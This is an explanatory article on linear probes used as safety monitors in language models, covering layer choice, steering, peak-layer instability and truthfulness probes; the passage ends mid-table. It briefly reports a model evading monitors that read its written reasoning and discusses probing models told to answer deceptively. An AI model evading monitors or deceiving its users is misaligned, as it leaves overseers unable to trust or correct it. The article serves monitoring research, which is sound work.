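# Where safety-relevant signals sit in different language models, and whether monitors can be moved between them

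## How probes read a language model, layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do so, it computes long lists of numbers, some of which carry information that matters for safety, such as whether a statement in the text is true, whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, or whether the model's own answer is wrong. A small classifier, called a probe, can often recover this information. A monitor is a probe that runs alongside a model in use and raises a flag when its output exceeds a threshold.

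The model computes its numbers in a sequence of stages called layers, and a probe usually reads only one layer. The best layer for a given signal differs from model to model. Anyone building a monitor has to choose a layer and check whether that layer and the probe still work when the developer replaces the model.

Probes are attractive partly because they are cheap. A developer can instead have a second language model check every request, but this can double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds little cost because it uses numbers the first model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as monitors built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models, at less than a ten-thousandth of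 the cost. Google now runs probes of this kind in Gemini.

Probes also do not depend on the model's description of what it is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it, but this reasoning need not match the computation behind the answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a simple probe predicted whether a model's final answer would be unsafe better than every tested method that used the reasoning text. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent. In November 2026, OpenAI found that in some tests its new model GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

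### From tokens to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens there in a way that most later work on probes has adopted. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feedforward part (also called an MLP). Each part takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. Nothing replaces the old vector outright. If h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts of layer k, then after layer ℓ the token's vector is

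h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

This running sum is called the residual stream. Here, an activation means the residual stream vector at one layer and one token.

The feedforward part handles each token's vector separately, whereas attention copies information from one token's vector into another's. In models that generate text, attention copies only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last token of a request can hold information about the whole request. Because layers add to the stream, information added by one layer stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a signal can remain readable across many neighbouring layers.

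*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the length of each activation vector as 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released Meta model with 32 layers. A request of 100 tokens produces 3,200 of these vectors, or about 13 million numbers. No single position in the vector has a fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Probes therefore identify directions in the space, each of which mixes many positions. For the same reason, the seventeenth number in one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth number in a separately trained model.

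### Two linear probes and a worked example

To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on them without changing it, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier to them. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline for the whole field. It gives each activation x a score

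score = w·x + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into an estimated probability that the request is harmful, so that a score of zero means one half. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b whose probabilities agree best with the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Tsatsos points out a property of the formula that matters whenever a model changes: only movement along w alters the score. If further training shifts an activation at right angles to w, the probe gives the same score as before.

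The other common probe, called the difference of means or sometimes the mass-mean probe, needs no fitting. Its direction is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. The score of a new activation is its dot product with that direction.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the methods work and how they differ. Suppose three harmful requests have the activations (3, 2), (4, 6) and (5, 4), and three harmless ones have (2, 5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The harmful mean is (4, 4) and the harmless mean is (1, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 2) and the score is 3x₁ + 2x₂. A logistic regression with almost no penalty on its weights gives a different direction, (5, −1), and b = −9 puts the boundary midway between the two classes.

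| Request | Activation | Difference of means: 3x₁ + 2x₂ | Logistic regression: 5x₁ − x₂ − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 2) | 13 | 4 |
| Harmful B | (4, 6) | 24 | 5 |
| Harmful C | (5, 4) | 23 | 12 |
| Harmless D | (2, 5) | 16 | −4 |
| Harmless E | (1, 0) | 3 | −4 |
| Harmless F | (0, 1) | 2 | −10 |

The standard measure of such a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the fraction of pairs of one harmful and one harmless request in which the harmful request scores higher. The six requests here form nine such pairs. Under the difference of means, B and C score above all three harmless requests, while A scores above E and F but below D, so eight of the nine pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 0.89. The logistic regression orders all nine correctly and has an AUROC of 1.0. Random scores would order about half the pairs correctly,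 giving an AUROC of about 0.5.

The two probes disagree because the second coordinate varies widely within each class, from 2 to 6 among the harmful requests and from 0 to 5 among the harmless ones. The difference of means does not account for that spread (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*), so D's high second coordinate lifts its score above A's. Logistic regression can give less weight to a coordinate that varies for unrelated reasons.

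A perfect score on the examples used to fit the probe proves very little, however. When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, some boundary will fit almost any labelling, even a random one. Tsatsos had 450 prompts and vectors of at least 3,584 numbers. A probe should be judged by its AUROC on examples kept out of the fit, preferably examples of a different kind. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with safe and unsafe requests that share the same alarming vocabulary. In one group, for instance, "kill" means stopping a computer program in some prompts and murder in others. Tsatsos then fitted the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth.

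AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor also needs a threshold. Its recall at that threshold is the share of real cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. With the difference of means above, a threshold of 10 gives a recall of 3 out of 3 and a false positive rate of 1 in 3. A threshold of 20 removes the false alarm but misses A. The AUROC is 0.89 at both thresholds. Two models can therefore give the same AUROC for a probe and still need different thresholds.

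### The models that researchers compare

Outsiders can read activations only in models they can run themselves, so most of the evidence comes from models whose developers have published the weights. These include the Llama family from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and Gemma from Google. Google develops Gemma separately from Gemini, whose weights it keeps private. Models within a family differ in size, which the name usually gives in billions of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has eight billion.

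One release often comes in several versions. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a base model trained further to follow requests and, usually, to decline some of them. A distilled model has learned from the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and several other distilled models by training Llama and Qwen models, each on 800,000 examples that it had curated with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Instruction-tuned and distilled models are both successors of the base model they started from.

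In the families that Tsatsos studied, the base model and its successors have the same number of layers and the same vector length, so a researcher can test the base model's probe on a successor without changing it. Models from different families can have different vector lengths. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights cannot score the 5,120-number vectors in Qwen2.5-14B. Even when the lengths match, a position in one model's vector does not correspond to the same position in the other's.

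### Which layer, and which token

To find the best layer for a signal, a researcher fits a probe at every layer and compares the AUROCs. The layer with the highest AUROC is the peak layer, though it can change when the researcher uses different examples. Comparisons between models use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, because models differ in how many layers they have. Layer 20, for example, has a relative depth of 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of about 0.44 for all three of their models, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B.

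A probe at a higher layer number can sit at a shallower relative depth if its model has more layers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) selected layer 12 to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier used layer 22 for the same purpose in Llama-3.3-70B. Because the larger model has 80 layers, Apollo's probe sat at a relative depth of 0.28, compared with 0.38 for Bajwa and Poesio's.

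Small differences in relative depth between papers deserve no weight, because authors count layers differently. Some call the first layer 0 and others call it 1. The widely used Hugging Face software returns the starting vectors as entry 0, so entry 15 holds what someone counting from zero would call layer 14. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) count from zero and divide the layer number by the number of layers minus one. Under their convention, a depth of 60% in a 32-layer model means layer 18, but 18 divided by 32 is 0.56. In a model of that size, a gap of 0.03 between two papers may come entirely from these differences in convention.

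Odonnat and colleagues also show that a layer number does not fully specify where a probe reads. They fitted probes to eight outputs per layer: the residual stream at the end of the layer and seven earlier internal steps. In language models, a probe at a fixed location, the normalisation just before the feedforward part at 60% depth, gave on average 86% of the improvement that an exhaustive search over layers and steps could give. Their tasks were general text classification, and most safety work reads the residual stream. Even so, layer numbers from two studies are comparable only if both studies read at the same point within the layer.

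The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. A probe may read only the last token, on the reasoning that attention has by then gathered information from the whole text, or it may score every token and average the scores. Two studies of the same layer of the same model may therefore have read quite different vectors. Bajwa and Poesio tried both methods. For recognising conversations with high stakes, such as a request for advice on a failing dam, the averaged logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.77 on real conversations unlike its training data, against 0.69 for the two probes that read only the last token. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim to please the user, a last-token probe did best, at 0.88, and the averaged probes did worst. This is probably because the sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and differed mainly in their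 final words, so averaging diluted the difference, whereas the evidence for high stakes was spread over the whole conversation.

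## Readable, used or steerable: three meanings of "where a signal sits"

Fitting a probe at every layer shows only where a signal is readable. Researchers who say that a signal "sits" at layer 14 often mean something stronger. They may mean that the model uses the signal there, so removing it would change the output, or that the signal is steerable there, so adding its direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. A monitor only needs a readable signal, but published layer numbers come from all three kinds of experiment, which often give different layers for the same model.

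### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, gives two reasons, besides the risk of fitting noise, why a high probe score does not show that a model uses the property being probed. The probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, or the information may be present but never used by later layers. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations, by removing part of them or swapping in activations from another input, and see whether the output changes.

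Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a removal test on a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label true or false. They then split each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

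Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high in both probe weight and estimated effect on the model's output. This flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features removed and on 27% with 54. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Part of this gap comes from the design, because they chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output. The gap also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other. More tellingly, removing the features that only the probe weighted heavily moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones but changed few answers, so much of the information this probe uses has little effect on the model's output.

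A model can use a signal for one purpose and not for another. In an exploratory test, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped the whole layer-20 activation of Qwen3.5-4B while the model was reasoning towards an answer. The swap often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no swap. A probe that reads a candidate answer at that layer may therefore be predicting the model's next few words rather than its final answer.

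A probe can also do badly at layers that influence a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's count, but a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe read the count well from the same positions, but swapping the activations there had little effect, probably because attention had stopped carrying information from those positions to the one that produces the answer. Similarly, a probe could read a signal at an earlier token in a late layer of a language model even if no later computation uses that signal.

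### Where adding a direction changes behaviour

Steering experiments add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. They can fail even where the model uses the activations. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of a grammatical task, adding a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tried. Swapping whole activations at particular layers did change the model's answers, and the pattern differed between base and instruction-tuned models.

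Bajwa and Poesio looked for the best reading layer and the best steering layers in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same data for both. For reading, they took the earliest layer at which a difference-of-means probe reached its highest AUROC in cross-validation. For steering, they added each layer's difference of means to a transcript that did not show the behaviour, then asked the model whether the transcript showed it. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

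effect = (D with steering − D without) / (D on transcripts that show the behaviour − D without).

Suppose D is −0.6 on ordinary transcripts and 0.4 on high-stakes ones. If steering raises D on the ordinary transcripts to −0.1, the effect is 0.5, half the distance between the classes. Bajwa and Poesio chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection (of 32) | Layers chosen for steering |
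|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For high stakes, the best reading layer comes ten layers after the end of the steering block. The design of the test may account for some of this. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript tokens, but the model gave its verdict at the last token of the prompt, so attention in a later layer had to move the change to that token. Steering at layer 8 leaves many more layers in which this can happen than steering at layer 20. The agreement for deception is also weaker than it looks. The AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000. Choosing the earlier of the tied layers put the detection layer inside the steering block, but a slightly different sample could have put it at layer 18.

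Whether a signal counts as "steerable" also depends on which behaviour one measures. On real conversations, the strongest high-stakes steering moved the model's verdict by 1.34 times the distance between the classes. When the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, a second language model's rating of how seriously they treated the situation rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. For sycophancy, one setting pushed the model's verdict the wrong way but raised the rating of its replies from near 1 to above 9, though the replies also became much less coherent.

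The choice of direction matters as much as the choice of layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) studied hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer for reading the signal in that model, logistic regression separated true from hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.943, against 0.815 for the difference of means. The difference of means was better for steering. Moving activations along it changed the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 0.058 across the steering range. Along the logistic regression's direction, accuracy stayed between 0.325 and 0.330, a narrower range than random directions produced. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that logistic regression was best for reading and the difference of means was best for steering for deception and high stakes, though not for sycophancy.

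Two models can also be equally readable but not equally steerable. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, which both handle images and text. Probes on the full activations identified the task almost perfectly at every layer of both models, but intervening along one direction had an effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no reliable effect in BAGEL.

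A single best steering layer may not exist at all. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models towards honesty. Their benchmark, MASK, first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, and counts it as honest when the two statements agree. They compared steering at one layer with steering across many layers, at a strength that follows a bell curve over depth:

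strength at layer ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²),

where μ is the layer at the centre and σ sets the width. Spreading the steering raised the honesty score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 20.8 to 38.0. It beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of the seven models, with Mistral-7B as the exception.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
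| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

In both Qwen models in the table, steering at one layer made the model less honest than no steering, even though Góral and colleagues had searched for the best layer and strength on a quarter of the benchmark. In the two models where they held the total strength fixed, spreading the steering across layers in a bell curve also beat an even spread, a random spread and a flat band centred on the best single layer, so its advantage did not come only from stronger steering.

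### How far the peak layer moves when the model stays the same

Comparisons between models usually rely on readability, and usually on one number per model, the peak layer, which can be unstable. Tsatsos, who mainly studied whether probes keep working on a model's successors, ran eight rounds for each base model, fitting on seven prompt groups and testing on the eighth. In each round, Tsatsos chose the layer where a difference of means did best on the seven fitting groups. Any two rounds for the same model shared six of those seven groups, as well as the signal, token positions and selection rule.

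| Base model | Number of layers | Layers chosen over the eight rounds | AUROC, layer chosen each round | AUROC, one fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 to 23 | 0.908 | 0.889 (layer 17) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 to 45 | 0.899 | 0.891 (layer 40) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 17 to 19 in seven rounds, 27 in one | 0.878 | 0.894 (layer 18) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 in six rounds, 29 and 47 in the others | 0.931 | 0.934 (layer 43) |

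In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the chosen layer moved by more than a third of the model's depth, but this hardly affected the AUROC. When Tsatsos fixed each model's layer at the median of the eight choices, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02, and in two models it rose slightly. Some of the movement may reflect the prompts, since the signal could be easiest to read at one depth for requests about privacy and at another for requests with double meanings. The peak was more stable in the other two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the chosen layers ranged from 12 to 23, a range that includes all three of Bajwa and Poesio's detection layers for the instruction-tuned version, each for a different behaviour.

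### Layers that score nearly alike

The most accurate layer can easily change from one search to the next when nearby layers are almost as accurate, as several studies have found. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful responses while a model is writing them. It uses the layer with the most accurate probe, which was layer 20 in Qwen3-8B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 34 in InternLM3-8B-Instruct. In a second search on Qwen and Llama, with longer responses and three random seeds, the original layers came within 0.25 percentage points of the best layer. On the data used for the original choice, accuracy varied between folds by 0.6 points in Qwen and 1.0 in Llama, which is too much noise to separate layers a quarter of a point apart.

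Lee and colleagues measured the flatness across layers more directly, with three models and three datasets. On one dataset, layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B all scored above 0.93, and the best layer scored 0.943. Averaged over all models and datasets, the best layer scored 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and a random layer 0.918. Averaging the predictions of the five best layers gave 0.954. They describe the signal as occupying a contiguous band of layers, whose position differs by model.

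A layer inside the band can work less well in practice than the best one. Lee and colleagues estimate that moving from the middle layer to their five-layer average removes 15% to 20% of false positives at a recall of 0.90, although the AUROC rises by only 0.013. That improvement would be useful to a developer, but it is little evidence of where in the band the signal "sits".

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reports even flatter curves. Its method detects hallucinations at nearly the same AUROC from any of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B or the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, with a slight peak near the middle. This is weak evidence about probes, because the method doesn't train one. It measures the statistical dependence between the activations for the prompt and those for the answer, which could be similar at every depth even if a linear probe's score were not.

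Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared selected layers with random ones for finding the token at which a hallucination begins. Most of their study concerns one model reading text that another has written, but for this check they used SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, on its own output. They selected the five attention outputs and five feedforward outputs where the average activations for factual and hallucinated text pointed in the most different directions. One random set of ten outputs did as well or better on F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged tokens that are real cases). For the simplest classifier, using the random set raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.44 but lowered AUROC from 0.900 to 0.854.

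This comparison used one random draw and one training run. Ten outputs scattered across a model will also usually include some from any broad informative band, so the result does not show that single layers are interchangeable. The selection rule may also have been poor. When Lee and colleagues ranked layers by the separation between classes instead of by probe performance, the top five averaged 0.943, no better than using every layer.

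### Two identical models, 3.3 layers apart

A plateau can make identical models appear to differ by chance. Suppose a signal can be read equally well from ten neighbouring layers of a 32-layer model, about the width of Bajwa and Poesio's plateau for deception. Noise in the sample of examples then decides which of the ten scores highest, and each is equally likely to do so. If two research groups study identical copies of this model with separate data, they could report peaks up to nine layers apart.

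There are 10 × 10 = 100 equally likely pairs of winners. In 10 of them the groups report the same layer. A gap of one layer occurs in 18 pairs, a gap of two in 16, and so on down to a gap of nine in 2 pairs. In general a gap of d occurs in 2(10 − d) pairs. Multiplying each gap by its number of pairs and adding up gives 330, so the average gap is 330/100 = 3.3 layers. For a plateau of n layers the same sum gives

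average gap = (n² − 1) / 3n.

The average gap of 3.3 layers is about a tenth of the depth of a 32-layer model. In 30 of the 100 pairs, the groups would report peaks at least five layers apart. With a plateau of 20 layers, the average gap would be 6.65 layers, or about a fifth of the depth. Even if both groups did everything correctly, a reader comparing their papers would see a difference between two identical models.

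Real plateaus are not perfectly flat, and a slight rise in the middle would bring the top-scoring layers closer together. Testing both copies on the same examples would also shrink the gap, because an unusual sample would affect both similarly. Testing them on different datasets can widen the gap.

### Evidence for a real difference in depth

A claim that a signal peaks deeper in one model than in another therefore needs the probe's score at every layer. These scores show whether the peak is sharp or lies on a plateau. They also show how much AUROC one model loses when it is probed at the other's best relative depth, which is more useful than the distance between the two peaks. If the loss is negligible, the difference in peak layer does not matter in practice for a monitor.

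The curves need error bars, ideally from resampling the examples many times and finding both peaks again in each sample. The spread between cross-validation folds is a poor substitute because the folds share most of their training data. Tsatsos warns that intervals computed from it are too narrow.

Both models must also process the same examples, and the probes must read the same token positions at the same point within the layer. Bajwa and Poesio's detection layers ranged from 12 to 20 in a single model when the behaviour and the data changed. If two papers had each studied a different one of those behaviours in a different model, it would be easy to attribute that gap to the models.

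Lee and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions. They plotted AUROC at every layer, with the spread between folds, for three base models on the same three datasets, and always read the last token. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers. The best layer was 12, 13 or 14 in Llama, depending on the dataset, and 14 or 16 in Mistral. Their peaks were at most two layers apart on the same dataset, a gap that a plateau could easily produce. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the best layer was 18 on all three datasets. This is a relative depth of 0.64, which is 0.21 to 0.27 deeper than Llama's peak on the same data. That difference is at least twice the average gap that a ten-layer plateau would produce by chance.

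## Truthfulness: is this statement true?

A probe can usually classify the sentence "The city of Lima is in Norway" as false from a language model's activations. It does this using the truthfulness signal, which concerns whether a statement the model reads is true, whoever wrote it. The error signal, by contrast, concerns whether the model's own answer is wrong. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) covers only statements that can be true or false, so it excludes even a question followed by its correct answer.

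In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements, using the activation at each statement's last token. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that this classifier failed on statements containing the word "not", so it may have learned a feature that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark tested three sizes of Llama-2 on very simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. The truth signal was clearer and more general in the larger models. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

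Marks and Tegmark also tested whether such probes only detect likely text. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth correlates at −0.89 with the probability the 70B model assigns to the text, because the most likely ending usually makes the statement false. Probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on datasets of this kind, so the models carry information about truth beyond plausibility.

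### Simple facts early, counting and arithmetic late

Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes at one chosen layer per model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes at every layer, using nine tasks that varied in how much work a statement demands of the model. Each probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activations, fitted to 70% of a task's examples and tested on the rest. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

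| What the statement contains | Example | Where a probe reads its truth |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Boston is in the United States | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| One negated fact | Boston is not in Australia | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
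| A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | Late layers, AUROC about 0.8 |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late layers, imperfectly |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, with a gradual rise |

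The order makes sense if a signal becomes readable only after the model has computed what the signal depends on. A model can retrieve the country of a city in one step, but it has to work out 37 + 15 before its activations can reflect whether 52 is right. The false sums were off by at most ten, so the model could not reject them as absurd. At layer 12, a probe for single-operation sums reached an AUROC of only about 0.65.

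The count over two cities behaves like a simple fact, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. To find where the difficulty starts, Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities. Most of the fall in AUROC, from nearly 1.0 to about 0.8, came with the third city, and longer lists added little. They acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, which could itself weaken the signal. But one more city barely lengthens a sentence, so the need to count is the more likely cause.

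The direction that separates true from false statements is also different in the harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, close to guessing, while a probe fitted on the five-city lists reached 0.82. A developer who tests a truth monitor only on simple facts would not notice this failure.

### Why a near-perfect probe can be backwards

In early layers, a probe can also fail on statements as simple as those it was trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain facts are nearly perfect on new plain facts from layer 8 onward. But when Poulis and colleagues tested the same probes on negated facts, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probes ranked almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. By the middle layers, the probes worked on negated facts too.

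An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5, which is what random guessing would give. It means the probe separates true statements from false ones well but scores the false ones higher. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature that would produce this result, namely how closely the two things in the sentence are associated.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do city and country belong together? |
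|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Peru | No | No |
| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

A probe for "belongs together" gives the same answers as a probe for truth on the first two rows and the opposite answers on the last two.

Poulis and colleagues measured this change across layers with a decomposition that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed in 2024. It writes the activation of a statement as

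activation = μ + τ·g + τ·p·q,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is the general truth direction, which ignores the word "not". The vector q is the polarity-dependent direction, whose sign flips when the statement contains a negation.

The formula shows when a probe will reverse. On plain statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(g + q), so a difference-of-means probe uses the direction g + q. On negated statements the averages differ by 2(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, the probe's average score for true negated statements minus its average for false ones is proportional to

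(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

When q is longer than g, this gap is negative and the probe ranks the negated statements backwards. When they are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance on those statements. Once g is longer, the probe works on both kinds of statement.

At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 9%. If these shares are proportional to |q|² and |g|², the gap on negated statements would be (0.09 − 0.38)/(0.09 + 0.38) = −0.62 times the gap on plain ones. At layer 12, each direction explained about 33%, so the expected gap on negated statements is zero. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. The arithmetic is only approximate for the probes of Poulis and colleagues, who used logistic regression, but it matches the layers where they saw the reversal and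 the recovery.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama-2-13B. They compared the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities with the direction for negated ones. The two directions were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and the same in later layers. These directions, g + q and g − q, are at right angles exactly when g and q have the same length. Marks and Tegmark show the right-angle stage at layer 12 of 40, a relative depth of 0.30, compared with 0.38 for layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

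Poulis and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which have 28, 26 and 42 layers. In all four models, probes transferred well among single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, so each model forms a direction that handles negation. Probes transferred poorly to the counting tasks in every model, whatever the prompt. Prompting the model to judge the statement improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts in the Llama models, but in the Gemma models it mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts. The layer range given above for the reversal comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a developer should measure it again before relying on an early layer in another model.

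### When the prompt asks for a verdict

Most truth probes read a statement with no question around it. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, probes for simple facts still became nearly perfect by the middle layers, but their direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. For sums with one or two operations, the AUROC now rose gradually and peaked only in the final layers.

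Part of this change comes from which token the probe reads. When the prompt ends with "Answer:", the last token is no longer the statement's own full stop. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the original. The request to judge also matters, because the direction changed less when a nonsense sentence replaced the question and "Answer:" stayed at the end. A developer who fits a truth probe on bare statements therefore cannot assume that it will work just before a chat model replies.

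In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label statements "True" or "False", with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be dishonest, or no instruction about honesty. Both models mostly obeyed. On plain statements, Llama's accuracy was 97% under the honest instruction and 10% under the dishonest one, and Gemma's was 98% and 16%. In all three conditions, probes were most accurate near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, which are relative depths of 0.44 and 0.50. For statements containing "and" or "or", and for facts from more varied sources, probe accuracy in Llama peaked at layer 16 instead, also a relative depth of 0.50.

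These probes predicted the label the model was instructed to give, which is the opposite of the truth under the dishonest instruction. Long and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each instruction. A probe fitted to reversed labels can succeed by reversing the sign of a truth direction, so equal accuracy under honest and dishonest instructions does not show that a monitor fitted on honest replies would keep working on dishonest ones. The peaks show where a model's forthcoming verdict is easiest to read. For an honest model judging easy statements, truth is easiest to read in nearly the same place.

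### Which models have a consistent truth direction

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether every model has a truth direction that still separates true from false statements when they are negated. They first ruled out that the probes create the direction themselves. On statements about animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.0, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were replaced with random ones. For each model, they then chose the layer where true and false statements lay furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. At that layer, they fitted probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

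| Model | Layers | Best layer, base model (chat version) | Relative depth, base model | Topics on which base-model probes survived negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
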